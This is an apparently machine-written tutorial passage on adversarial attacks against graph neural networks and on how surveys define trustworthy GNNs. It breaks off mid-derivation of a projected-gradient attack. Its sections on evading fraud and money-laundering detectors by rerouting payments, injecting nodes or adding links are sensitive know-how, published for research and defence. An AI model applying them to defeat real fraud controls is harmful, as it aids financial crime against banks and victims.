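# Adversarial attacks and defences on graph data, and what makes a graph neural network trustworthy

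## Graph neural networks and how an attacker can interfere with them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions about things with links between them. Its input is a graph, which consists of nodes, such as bank accounts, web users or the atoms of a molecule, and edges, such as payments, friendships or chemical bonds. For each node, the network computes a list of numbers, called a representation, from the features of the node and its neighbours. Researchers use GNNs to screen drugs, recommend products and detect fraud.

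A node's neighbours help determine its prediction, so an attacker can change the prediction by changing the node's links, without touching its features. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of credit scoring. A model may learn that people with many creditworthy friends tend to be creditworthy, and a criminal can exploit this by connecting to creditworthy people on Facebook or LinkedIn, with almost no effort. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) showed that a few changes to links and features were enough to lower the accuracy of node classification significantly. Later attacks extract private information from a GNN or make it treat groups less equally, and surveys now treat protection against all of these attacks as part of trustworthiness.

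### Graphs as matrices, and the three tasks

A program can store a graph of N nodes as two matrices. The adjacency matrix A is N × N, and its entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins node i to node j and 0 if not. The feature matrix X has a row for each node and a column for each feature. In Cora, a small citation network used in a large share of attack papers, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,429 citations. Each row of X has 1,433 entries describing the words in one paper, and every paper belongs to one of seven subject classes.

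Models on graphs mostly perform one of three tasks. Node classification predicts the class of each node when only some nodes have known labels, for instance whether an account belongs to a fraudster. Link prediction estimates whether an edge exists, or will appear, between two nodes. Graph classification gives one label to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule has a certain function. Most attack research concerns node classification, as Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018) noted in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, a survey they later extended.

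### The graph convolutional layer

Many attack papers take as their victim the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Each of its layers computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW)

Here H holds the current representations, one row per node, and in the first layer H is X. W is a matrix of weights, learned in training, that turns each node's old features into new ones. The same W applies to every node. The non-linear function σ, usually ReLU, is applied to each number; ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result H′ is the input to the next layer.

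The matrix Â lets nodes affect one another. To build it, one sets every diagonal entry of A to 1, which gives each node an edge to itself (a self-loop), so that its own representation counts along with its neighbours'. One then divides each entry (i, j) by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of edges at node i, including the self-loop. Without this division, a node with hundreds of neighbours would have a far larger representation than a node with two. Row i of ÂH is therefore a weighted sum of the representations of node i and its neighbours. Computing this sum is the message-passing step, which other GNNs carry out with different formulas.

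Kipf and Welling used two layers, followed by softmax, which turns the final scores into class probabilities. With two layers, a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away, so an attacker can alter it by changing an edge that does not touch the node. Because of the division by √(dᵢdⱼ), a new neighbour with few edges gets more weight than one with many. Training adjusts W but takes Â directly from the data, and nothing in the formula distinguishes a genuine edge from one that an attacker added.

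### Learning settings and homophily

Experiments on Cora usually follow the transductive setting, in which the model trains on a single graph that already contains the nodes it must classify, with their features and links but without their labels. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class, about 5% of Cora. In the inductive setting, the model makes predictions for nodes or graphs that were absent from training, as when a bank trains a model on last month's payments and runs it on today's. An attacker who changes the links around a transductive target before training also changes the model, because those links are part of the training data. In the inductive setting, the attacker can wait until the model is trained and then arrange new links around a new account.

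Summing over neighbours works best when linked nodes tend to share a class, a tendency called homophily. Citation networks are homophilous because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. The opposite tendency is heterophily. For example, a fraudster's account may deal mainly with honest victims. Kipf and Welling were wary of assuming homophily outright, since an edge may carry information other than similarity, so they let the network learn from the links through W. Still, most attacks were first tried on homophilous graphs. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) criticised an earlier benchmark for ignoring the distinction, and tested attacks on Cora, two similar citation networks, and two heterophilous graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon.

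### A worked example

A simplified layer shows why added links are so effective. Each node has a single score, positive for "honest" and negative for "fraudulent". The layer omits W and σ and replaces each score with the unweighted average of the node's own score and its neighbours' scores.

Suppose a node scores 0.2 and its one neighbour scores 1. Their average is (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6, so the model classifies the node as honest. If an attacker links the node to two others that score −1, the average becomes (0.2 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.2 and the node's class flips, although its own score is still 0.2.

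A node with the same score and ten neighbours scoring 1 is much harder to attack. Ten hostile links lower its average to 0.2/21, just above zero, and the eleventh makes it negative. In general, a node with k such neighbours needs k + 1 hostile links. Real GNNs don't follow such an exact rule, but Ngo and colleagues also found that nodes with many edges are harder to attack, and they suspect that studies that test few such nodes overstate how well attacks work.

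The predicted class doesn't change until an attack succeeds, so an attacker needs a finer measure of progress. The usual measure is the classification margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. If a model gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and the other two classes 0.2 and 0.1, the margin is 0.5. Each well-chosen edge lowers the margin, and the prediction is wrong once the margin falls below zero. A defender can also use the margin as a rough measure of how exposed a node is.

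The example assumes homophily. If honest accounts instead deal mostly with accounts unlike themselves, a trained model may count an unlike neighbour as evidence of honesty, and an attacker would have to add different links.

### The threat model

A robustness result means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and can change.

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model is making predictions and its weights are fixed. A poisoning attack changes the training data, so the model learns the wrong weights. Both can use the same altered edges, and Ngo and colleagues tested each altered graph on the model they had already trained and on a copy retrained on that graph.

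Attackers also differ in whom they want misclassified: a fraudster cares about one or a few accounts, while a saboteur may want the model to fail everywhere. Sun and colleagues call the first an integrity attack and the second an availability attack, and note that defenders notice a poisoned model more easily when its overall performance drops. Papers use the word "targeted" inconsistently. Many use it for any attack on chosen nodes, but Dai and colleagues call such an attack "non-targeted" if the attacker accepts any wrong class.

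Researchers usually sort attackers into three levels by how much they know about the model under attack, called the victim model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its weights. A grey-box attacker knows the training data but not the model, so they train a surrogate model on the same data and attack that, hoping the changes also fool the victim. A black-box attacker can only submit queries and read the answers. Dai and colleagues divide black-box attacks further by whether the answers include the model's confidence or only a class, and by whether the attacker may query the instance under attack.

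These definitions vary. Ngo and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean access to the training data and labels, whereas *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives knowledge of the model's architecture alone as an example. Two "grey-box" results may therefore involve quite different attackers. White-box access is rare in practice, as Chen and colleagues concede, but it gives an estimate of the worst that could happen.

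An attacker may add or remove edges, alter node features, falsify training labels or inject new nodes. Injection is often the most practical option on real platforms, because anybody can open an account but few people can edit somebody else's friendships. The attack in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) poisons a graph by adding fake nodes with fake labels and linking them to genuine nodes, to lower accuracy across the whole graph. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) consider a gang that wants several of its members to pass as honest at once. They simulated such gangs injecting nodes in data on spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud.

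The perturbation budget, finally, limits how much the attacker may change. Ngo and colleagues write it as

Σ|X − X′| + Σ|A − A′| ≤ Δ

where X′ and A′ are the altered matrices and each pair of nodes counts once. With binary features, Δ is simply the number of features and edges that the attacker flips. The formula charges the same price for a changed word in a paper as for a changed citation, which is convenient, though an attacker would seldom find the two equally easy.

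### One formula for evasion and poisoning

Early papers each wrote down the attacker's problem in their own way, which made methods hard to compare. Sun and colleagues proposed a single formulation, which in slightly simpler notation is

maximise Σᵢ L(f(cᵢ, Ĝ; θ⋆), yᵢ) over all Ĝ in Φ(G),

where θ⋆ is the θ that minimises Σⱼ L(f(cⱼ, G′; θ), yⱼ).

G is the original graph, Ĝ the altered one, and Φ(G) the set of altered graphs that the attacker is allowed to produce. The model f, with parameters θ, predicts a label for a target c, which can be a node, a link or a whole graph, and y is the true label. The loss L is large when the prediction is bad. In the first line, the attacker tries to make the model's loss on the targets as large as possible. The second line is ordinary training, in which the model's owner makes the loss on the training examples as small as possible.

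The type of attack depends on G′, the graph used for training. If G′ is the clean graph G, the formula describes evasion, where θ⋆ is fixed and the attacker only has to search for an input that makes the model fail. If G′ is the altered graph Ĝ, the formula describes poisoning. Poisoning takes much more computation because every change the attacker considers leads to a different θ⋆, so in principle the attacker would have to retrain the model to learn the effect of changing a single edge.

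A further condition, Q(Ĝ, G) < ε, keeps the altered graph Ĝ close to the original graph G. Q measures the distance between the two graphs, and ε is the limit on that distance. The formula does not specify which measure to use, and Sun and colleagues consider this choice one of the field's unsolved problems.

### Why graphs are harder to attack than images

Attacks on image classifiers came first. They can shift every pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction raises the loss, but an edge in a graph is either present or absent. The gradient tells an attacker how the loss responds to a very small change, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of adding or removing a whole edge. Trying every combination of changes is also infeasible. Cora's 2,708 nodes form about 3.7 million pairs, and there are more than 10³⁰ ways to choose five of them to flip.

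Exhaustive search works when the attacker's budget is tiny. Dai and colleagues allowed the deletion of one edge within two steps of each target and tried every such deletion against a graph convolutional network. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 70.7% on their Cora test nodes, and from 88.7% to 85.2% on a graph of one day's e-commerce transactions with 2.4 million nodes. No method could have done better under that rule, so they used these results to judge their faster attacks. For larger budgets, attackers need approximate methods to find harmful edges.

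Images are also convenient because people can look at an altered one and judge whether it still seems the same. Nobody can do this with the adjacency matrix of a payment network, so "unnoticeable" needs a numerical definition. The most common choice is to limit the number of changed edges, but even a few changes can be conspicuous. The average paper in Cora has about four links, so adding five would more than double its total. Dai and colleagues therefore restricted both the number and location of changes. They argued that in a friendship network, it looks suspicious to add or drop many friends in a short time, or to befriend someone with whom one has no friend in common.

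Zügner and colleagues required their changes to preserve important characteristics of the data. According to Sun and colleagues, one of these was the degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one edge, how many have two, and so on. Any feature added to a node had to plausibly occur with the node's existing features. Each rule guards against detection by one kind of inspection, and an attack that passes one inspection may fail another.

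An attack may also change the true answer. If most of a paper's citations are replaced, the paper may now belong to another subject, and a model that changes its prediction has made no mistake. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by having the model count the separate pieces of a graph, because a simple algorithm can give the right answer before and after the attack. No such algorithm exists for credit or fraud, so attackers are limited to small budgets partly to make it likely that the true answer stays the same.

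### Money laundering as a practical case

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, worked through these choices for a criminal who moves money through a set of accounts. A matrix of zeros and ones is a poor record of payments, because two accounts may trade many times. In their transaction data, over 91% of transactions were between accounts that had several payments between them. They therefore gave each payment its own column, with −1 in the payer's row and +1 in the recipient's. To reroute a payment, the attacker moves the +1 to another row.

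Their attack is a white-box evasion attack. The launderer can redirect only illicit payments, and only to other criminal accounts, but cannot change senders, amounts or dates, or add or remove payments. A redirected payment between two criminal accounts is still illicit, so its true label does not change. The budget ranges from 1% to 50% of the illicit payments.

The victim model ranks payments by how likely they are to be illicit. Heijmans and colleagues scored the ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which suits data in which illicit payments are rare. On a realistic synthetic benchmark from IBM, the attack cut this score by up to a fifth. Redirecting the same number of payments at random did much less harm, so most of the damage came from the choice of payments and recipients. With budgets of 5% or less, the loss stayed under 5%, so a launderer would have to reorganise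 a good part of the business to gain much.

In a separate test on artificial payment patterns, they tried to keep the attack inconspicuous by penalising changes to the number of two-way transfers and three-account loops in the network, which are typical laundering patterns that a bank might monitor. A light penalty brought those counts much closer to their original values and reduced the attack's effect by less than one percentage point. They acknowledge that a bank that monitors other statistics might still notice the attack, and they did not use the penalty in the laundering experiments.

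The attacker in these experiments is in some ways stronger than a real one. A real launderer does not have the bank's model or its full record of transactions. The experiments also let the attacker use every account that ever sends or receives an illicit payment, as though a single organisation ran them all. But real launderers can open new accounts and split payments into smaller ones, which the experiments forbid.

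## How surveys define a trustworthy graph neural network

A bank needs its GNN to resist attacks like the launderer's, but it also has to keep its customers' payments private, treat different groups of customers alike and give a reason when it freezes an account. The first surveys in the field covered only attacks and defences. Since 2022, several have grouped these other demands under the heading of trustworthiness, but they differ on what the term includes.

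### From attack surveys to trustworthiness

In the expanded version of their 2018 survey, Sun and colleagues covered more than a hundred papers. They first divided attacks and defences by whether they concerned GNNs or other graph methods, then sorted the attacks by type, task and the attacker's knowledge. They admitted that nobody could say which attack or defence was best for a given task, because papers pursued different goals on different data.

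In 2020, Chen and colleagues criticised Sun and colleagues for leaving defences unexplored, though the expanded version of Sun and colleagues' survey has a whole section on them. Chen and colleagues also rated attackers by their knowledge of the data, separately from their knowledge of the model. An attacker with "perfect knowledge" has the entire graph, the features and the true labels. They call this impractical, yet it was the most common setting in the studies they reviewed. They group the metrics specific to attacks and defences into effectiveness, efficiency and imperceptibility. Both surveys deal only with adversaries, so they don't cover models that discriminate when nobody is attacking them.

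*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) bases its definition on the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI, which rest on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. The survey splits prevention of harm into robustness and privacy, keeps fairness and explainability, and leaves human autonomy to research on human–computer interaction. The resulting four aspects, which later authors often cite, therefore cover the part of the EU's principles for which GNN researchers had computational methods.

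At about the same time, *Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) covered the same four aspects and added accountability and environmental well-being. The *Proceedings of the IEEE* published the survey in 2024 with all six aspects.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning*, divided the subject differently, into accuracy, reliability, explainability and privacy protection. Reliability means resistance to three threats, which they write in symbols:

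- inherent noise: the training data are (A + εₐ, X + εₓ, Y + εᵧ)
- distribution shift: P_train(G, Y) ≠ P_test(G, Y)
- adversarial attack: maximise L(Ĝ, Y) over graphs Ĝ ≈ G

In the first line, each ε is an error in the links, features or labels. For example, a laboratory may record a protein interaction that never happened, or a user may fill in a false profile. In the second line, the test data come from a different distribution P than the training data, for example molecules with cores that were not in the training data. The third line is the attacker's problem from the previous section.

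Grouping these makes sense because some remedies help with more than one. A model that learns to ignore irrelevant edges, for example, may cope better with both recording errors and planted edges. But noise is accidental, while an attacker looks for the most damaging graph they can produce. A model that handles noise well may therefore still fail under attack, and a single "reliability" score could hide this difference. Zhang and colleagues report that random failures are often less severe than attacks, as in the launderer's case.

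Wu and colleagues place fairness under sub-population shift rather than giving it its own heading. In this shift, the same groups appear in training and testing but in different proportions, as when a model is trained on few members of a minority and then used on many. Wu and colleagues also mention societal bias in graph data as a cause of unfairness, but their definition of the shift doesn't cover it. For example, a model trained on biased loan decisions can be unfair even if the proportions never change.

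| Survey | Aspects | How it defines them | Metrics named | Left out as separate aspects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | Attacks and defences | One formula for evasion and poisoning, with a limit on changes | Those used in the papers reviewed | Privacy, fairness, explainability |
| Chen and colleagues | Attacks and defences | The attacker raises the model's loss on chosen targets | Attack success rate, average defence rate, measures of efficiency and imperceptibility | Privacy, fairness, explainability |
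| Dai, Zhao and colleagues | Privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability | By way of the EU's principles: no harm or misuse, no unfair bias, transparent decisions | Fairness definitions for graphs, experimental settings for explanations | Human autonomy, accountability, environmental well-being |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same four, plus accountability and environmental well-being | A competent GNN that incorporates the aspects | Attack success rate, faithfulness of explanations, group and individual fairness, inference time and others | Human oversight, generalisation to unfamiliar data |
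| Wu and colleagues | Accuracy, reliability, explainability, privacy | Reliability is resistance to noise, shift and attack | Accuracy against the true labels | Fairness, accountability, environmental well-being |

### What graphs change

Zhang and colleagues took their aspects from general work on trustworthy AI, then looked at how each differs for graph data. Robustness differs because changes to edges are discrete, unlike changes to pixels.

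One can explain an image classifier by highlighting a region of the picture, but the explanation for a GNN is a set of nodes or edges, or a subgraph, such as the part of a molecule that supports the predicted function. These parts of the graph have no fixed size or shape, so explaining a GNN takes methods designed for graphs.

Privacy has to cover edges as well as nodes. A clinic can delete a patient's diagnosis from the data, but a link to a cancer specialist may still reveal it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that a person's data also involve their neighbours, so one person's privacy depends partly on what others disclose.

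Fairness research often assumes that samples are independent and come from the same distribution. In a table of loan applicants, this means that knowing one row doesn't help predict the next. Edges break this assumption, because a GNN's prediction for one applicant depends on the applicants linked to them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that graphs need their own fairness definitions, such as ones that use the similarity between linked nodes. They acknowledge in a note that some general methods never relied on independence, in which case the difference may be small.

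### Accountability

Zhang and colleagues describe accountability as the ability to determine whether a system meets procedural and substantive standards. Researchers have used the word for several things, including detecting misbehaviour, giving evidence of it to a third party, tracing it to somebody and imposing a penalty. From these uses and the European Commission's guidelines, Zhang and colleagues set three objectives for an accountable GNN. Development should include assessment and certification throughout, so that violations can be detected and traced to whoever is responsible. Auditors should be able to inspect records such as event logs. People should also be able to correct the system easily.

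Most of the work surveyed concerns the first objective, and much of it is benchmarking. A benchmark may show that a model is less accurate than its developer expected, and help trace the fault to the model's architecture or training. Accuracy can vary with properties of the graph, such as the number of edges per node, so a benchmark needs to cover different kinds of graph.

Other methods check whether anyone has tampered with the system. Before deployment, the owner can compute a hash, a short code derived from the model, and later compare it with the hash of the running model. Another method keeps a set of inputs whose outputs change visibly if someone alters the model even slightly. A third checks the training by examining the initial, intermediate and final versions of the model, but developers have to save those versions as they train, which adds overhead. Researchers devised most of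 these checks for other neural networks, but Zhang and colleagues expect them to work for GNNs with little change.

These checks cover only part of what people normally mean by accountability. A hash can show that a bank is running the model it approved, but not who is responsible if a customer's account is wrongly frozen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there have been few attempts to make GNNs accountable, and that existing work doesn't address legal or ethical violations.

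### Environmental well-being

The sixth aspect is well-being, which Zhang and colleagues note can mean anything from shareholder value to ending poverty. They therefore cover only the environmental part, where technical work exists, and in practice they review efficiency. Their metrics include inference time, memory use and nodes processed per joule of energy.

The efficiency of GNNs is limited mostly by the size and irregularity of the data, while elsewhere in AI the main limit is the size and design of the model. Friendster, an online gaming network, has 65.6 million nodes and over 1.8 billion edges, and Pinterest's graph of users and items takes up 18 terabytes. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which loading data took 74% of a graph convolutional network's training time. To make GNNs more efficient, researchers train on samples of the graph, compress models or build special hardware,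 which Zhang and colleagues say runs GNNs two to three times faster.

Efficiency is reasonable to measure, but it is a weak proxy for environmental effect. If a company doubles the number of nodes it processes per joule and then processes three times as many nodes in total, its energy use rises by half. Inference time is an even weaker proxy, because a company can often shorten it by adding machines.

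### Testing the definition

Zhang and colleagues first define a trustworthy GNN as one "developed with the key aspects of trustworthiness in mind". They later reword the definition as "competent GNNs that incorporate core aspects of trustworthiness", where "competent" means accurate. This version covers the six aspects and any "other trust-oriented characteristics".

Taken literally, the first wording would let a team consider all six aspects carefully, fail at each, and still have built a trustworthy GNN. The second wording is better because it describes the model rather than what its developers thought about. But "incorporate" could mean anything from adding one weak defence to proving that no small change can alter a prediction. Zhang and colleagues name metrics for every aspect, but neither wording sets a minimum for them or a rule for combining them. In their conclusion, they call the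 trade-off between aspects an open problem.

Privacy comes closest to having a threshold, since they write that a private GNN generally requires "no leakage of private data". Few useful models could meet it because, as they note, two linked nodes tend to receive similar predictions, which is often enough for an attacker to guess that the link exists. They also accept the success rate of privacy attacks as a less strict measure, but don't say how low it should be.

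Because the definition has no rule for combining its criteria, it doesn't determine which of two models is more trustworthy, or whether either is trustworthy at all. Suppose model A keeps 75% accuracy under attack and has a statistical parity difference of 12 percentage points, meaning that one group gets the favourable prediction that much more often than another. Model B keeps 68% accuracy and has a gap of 3 points. If each model is scored as accuracy minus w times the gap, where w is the weight given to fairness, A scores 75 − 12w and B scores 68 − 3w, so A scores higher if w is below 7/9 and B scores higher if it is above. If a regulator instead requires at least 70% accuracy and a gap of at most 5 points, both models fail. All of these rules are compatible with the definition.

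Zhang and colleagues could reply that a universal threshold would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. They call their framework open, intend others to add aspects to it, and give examples in which different aspects matter most. An anomaly detector must withstand attack, and a credit-scoring system must not turn people down because of gender or race. A drug-discovery system should give reasons that a chemist can follow, but demographic fairness does not apply to molecules.

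This is a good reason to leave numbers out of a general definition, but not to leave out the step of choosing them. The definition could have required developers to state, for their particular use, which aspects apply, what attacker they assume and what result would count as failure, and then to test the model against that statement. The survey's discussion of accountability already provides a basis for this requirement, because nobody can detect a violation without a standard. Without that step, "trustworthy GNN" works well as the name of a research field, but buyers and regulators cannot use it to check a model.

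If the list can always grow, however, nobody can show that a model satisfies all of it. The definition also doesn't say whose demands come first when the parties who may trust a GNN want opposite things. Zhang and colleagues include model owners, users, regulators and society as a whole among these parties. An owner, for example, may want to keep the model's parameters secret while a regulator wants to inspect them.

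### Official lists

The EU guidelines that Dai, Zhao and colleagues drew on also contain a longer and more practical list. In *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its principles into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
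- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Zhang and colleagues' six aspects correspond roughly to the last six EU requirements, though environmental well-being covers much less than its EU counterpart. They chose the aspects that technical reviews of trustworthy AI recognised most often, rather than taking them from the EU list. Their overview includes two guidelines, China's 2019 governance principles and the 2017 Montreal Declaration, which contain items with no obvious metric, such as agile governance and democratic participation.

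Neither survey lists human agency and oversight as a separate aspect. Zhang and colleagues include a related requirement under accountability, that people be able to correct a GNN. But a GNN could score well on every metric they name even if the bank's investigators had no power to unfreeze an account.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed. The list does not include the environment. NIST separates reliability from security, whereas Wu and colleagues group accidental errors with deliberate attacks.

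NIST issued the framework for voluntary use and left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, which supports the reply that thresholds depend on use. But NIST also asks organisations to work out that tolerance, measure risks and document the results, and Zhang and colleagues' definition lacks this step.

### Surveys and benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Broad reviews still use the four aspects. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* cites them as the components of trustworthy graph learning. It also discusses uncertainty, because GNNs are often overconfident. For example, a model may assign 90% confidence to predictions that are right much less often. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also describes the four as interconnected dimensions of trustworthiness.

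Work on newer kinds of model follows the list less closely. *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (Xue, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that combine GNNs with large language models (LLMs) under four categories: reliability, robustness, privacy and reasoning. Its definition of reliability is narrower than Wu and colleagues' because it covers only accidental noise and distribution shift, while deliberate attacks fall under robustness.

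Xue and colleagues do not include fairness among their categories, although some of the methods they review could affect it. In one method, an LLM suggests adding or removing an edge between two nodes based on whether it judges them to belong to the same class. Any prejudice in the LLM's judgements could enter the graph. The survey found little work on protecting privacy, and most studies of privacy used LLMs to carry out attacks. It also warns that many users can't afford to run an LLM themselves and may expose sensitive data by sending it to a public service. One remedy is to train a smaller model to imitate the combined system.

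A graph foundation model is pretrained on several graphs so that it can be adapted to new graphs and tasks. The survey *Graph Foundation Models* (2025) presents robustness and trustworthiness together as a direction for future research, and lists distribution shift, adversarial changes, missing or noisy data, and fairness as concerns.

A year later, *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in a benchmark of twelve methods and twenty-five datasets. The benchmark measures resistance to corrupted data, performance under distribution shift and class imbalance, fairness, and whether the parts of a graph that an explanation picks out support the prediction better than random parts do. It does not cover privacy or adaptive attacks, two of the main concerns of the older surveys.

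Guo and colleagues chose not to combine the results into one score. Their data support this choice, because the foundation model LLaGA was more robust to noisy features than to missing edges, while the reverse was true of UniGraph2, another foundation model.

A single test can rank models differently by stability and by accuracy. On BACE, a set of molecules, models were tested with a random split of the data and with a split in which the test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where guessing earns about 50. GraphSAGE, an older GNN, had the smallest drop, from 66.7 to 56.9. The foundation model OFA fell much further, from 84.0 to 66.6, but still finished almost ten points ahead. A chemist who set a limit on the drop could therefore choose GraphSAGE, while one who set a minimum final score could choose OFA.

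## Evasion attacks, which change the graph after training

A model's robustness score depends on how well the attacker finds harmful edges. An evasion attacker can measure the effect of any edit by running the model on the altered graph, but testing every possible edit takes too many runs. Flipping a pair of nodes means adding the edge between them if it is absent and removing it if it is present. Cora has 3.7 million possible flips, so an attacker who makes five flips, testing all of them each time to find the best one, would need more than 18 million runs for a single target. Published attacks differ mainly in how they avoid those runs.

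### Nettack

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes each candidate change cheap to evaluate by attacking a simpler surrogate model. They took the two-layer graph convolutional network and removed the ReLU between its layers. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix W, and the class scores of all nodes become

Â²XW

For a target node v with class y, the attacker tries to maximise

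Lₛ = max over c ≠ y of [Â²XW](v, c) − [Â²XW](v, y)

This is the surrogate's classification margin with the sign reversed, so the surrogate misclassifies v as soon as Lₛ is positive.

The attacker first trains the surrogate on the clean graph, which fixes W. Nettack then scores every permitted change by the value Lₛ would have after it. When an edge changes, XW stays the same, and the score depends only on the target's row of Â². That row is zero for every node more than two steps from the target. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in the row in constant time when an edge flips, without multiplying the matrices again.

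Features are easier, because Lₛ is linear in X once the competing class c is fixed. Adding word i to node u changes Lₛ by

[Â²](v, u) × (W(i, c) − W(i, y))

The first factor is node u's influence on the target, and the second is how much more the word counts towards the wrong class than towards the right one.

Nettack uses a greedy search. It makes the edge or feature change with the highest score, scores all candidates again on the new graph, and repeats until the budget runs out. It never undoes a change, and it can miss two edges that do harm only in combination.

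In what Zügner and colleagues call a direct attack, the attacker controls the target node itself. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls only other nodes and can change only their features and links. For example, a fraudster who has hijacked a few accounts could alter them to change the prediction for another account.

### Nettack's plausibility tests

Before it scores a change to an edge, Nettack checks that the degree distribution would stay plausible. In many real networks, the share of nodes with d edges is roughly proportional to d^(−α), where α is a constant of the network. Nettack estimates α for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for the degrees of both graphs pooled together, and then computes

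Λ = 2 [l(original) + l(altered) − l(pooled)]

where l is the log-likelihood of the degrees under the fitted curve. If one curve fits both graphs about as well as two separate curves do, Λ is close to zero. Nettack permits an edge only if Λ stays below 0.004. This is a strict limit, since two independent samples from the same distribution would exceed it 95% of the time. An altered graph can still pass because it shares nearly all its edges with the original.

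The check on features uses a graph of words, in which two words have a link if they occur together in at least one paper. Nettack may add word i to a paper with the set of words S only if

p(i | S) = (1/|S|) Σ E(i, j)/dⱼ, summed over the words j in S,

is above a threshold. E(i, j) is 1 if words i and j have a link, and dⱼ is the number of links of word j. The formula gives the probability of reaching word i by starting at a random word of the paper and following one random link. Very common words have many links, so sharing a paper with them counts for little. Zügner and colleagues set the threshold at half the highest probability that any word could reach. With this check, the words that Nettack changed most often in papers on neural networks included "probabilistic" and "bayesian". Without it they included "david", which had occurred in no such paper. Removing a word is always allowed,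 because it creates no new combination.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on models left fixed after training (evasion) and on models retrained on the altered graph (poisoning). Direct attacks on a version of Cora succeeded against almost every target in both settings. Their tables cover only the retrained models, which they considered the harder and more realistic case for transductive learning. On retrained models, the share of targets that a graph convolutional network classified correctly fell from 90% to 1% on Cora, from 88% to 2% on the citation network Citeseer, and from 93% to 6% on a network of political blogs. Linking Cora targets to random nodes of other classes left 61% correctly classified, and influencer attacks through five neighbours left 67%.

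The budget, which was each target node's degree plus two, explains part of this success. In the averaging example, a node with k supportive neighbours needed k + 1 hostile links, so an attacker with k + 2 changes can outnumber the genuine links around any node. The choice of edges also mattered a good deal, because the random attack did far worse with the same budget. A direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker saw only the 10% of Cora closest to the target, whereas an influencer attack needed to see about 75%.

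### Flipping the edge with the largest gradient

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, kept the full network, including its ReLU, and used its gradient to rank the edges. Their attack, FGA, computes

g(i, j) = ∂Lᵥ/∂A(i, j)

where Lᵥ is the model's loss on the target v. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, while FGA uses the gradient with respect to the links to raise it. A positive g(i, j) suggests adding the edge, and a negative one suggests removing it. In an undirected graph, FGA averages g(i, j) and g(j, i). It then flips the pair with the largest absolute value, ignoring any edge that it would have to add twice or remove when it isn't there, and recomputes the gradient before the next flip.

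One gradient computation ranks every pair in the graph, but the ranking can be wrong. In the averaging example, where the node's average starts at 0.6, the predicted drop from adding a full hostile link is 0.8, but the actual drop is 0.53. Zügner and colleagues found that gradients often differed from the actual changes in the loss, sometimes in sign. Their gradient baseline was almost as strong as Nettack on Cora, where it left 3% of targets correctly classified, but much weaker on the political blogs, where it left 41%.

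Chen, Wu and colleagues reported the opposite ranking, with FGA ahead of Nettack. Like any evasion attack, FGA selects its edges on a model with fixed weights, but in their white-box experiments the team retrained the victim model on the altered graph. The results are therefore poor evidence of how FGA performs against a model that is not retrained. The team also ran other methods on the altered graphs, such as DeepWalk, which learns representations from random walks, to test whether edges chosen on one model would harm another.

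### Projected gradient descent

FGA commits to one flip at a time. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, instead optimised all flips together. They gave each of the n = N(N − 1)/2 pairs a variable sⱼ, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 if not, and then allowed every value in between. The relaxed problem is

minimise f(s) = Σᵢ fᵢ(s), subject to 0 ≤ sⱼ ≤ 1 for every j and Σⱼ sⱼ ≤ ε

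Here fᵢ is low when the model does badly on node i, and ε is the perturbation budget. A value of 0.3 in s gives a missing edge a weight of 0.3 and reduces an existing edge's weight to 0.7. Because s can now change by small amounts, the attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints.

Each step of PGD moves s a short way in the direction that lowers f. The result, a, may break the constraints, so PGD replaces it with the nearest point that satisfies them. With P for the operation that raises negative entries to 0 and lowers entries above 1 to 1, this projection is

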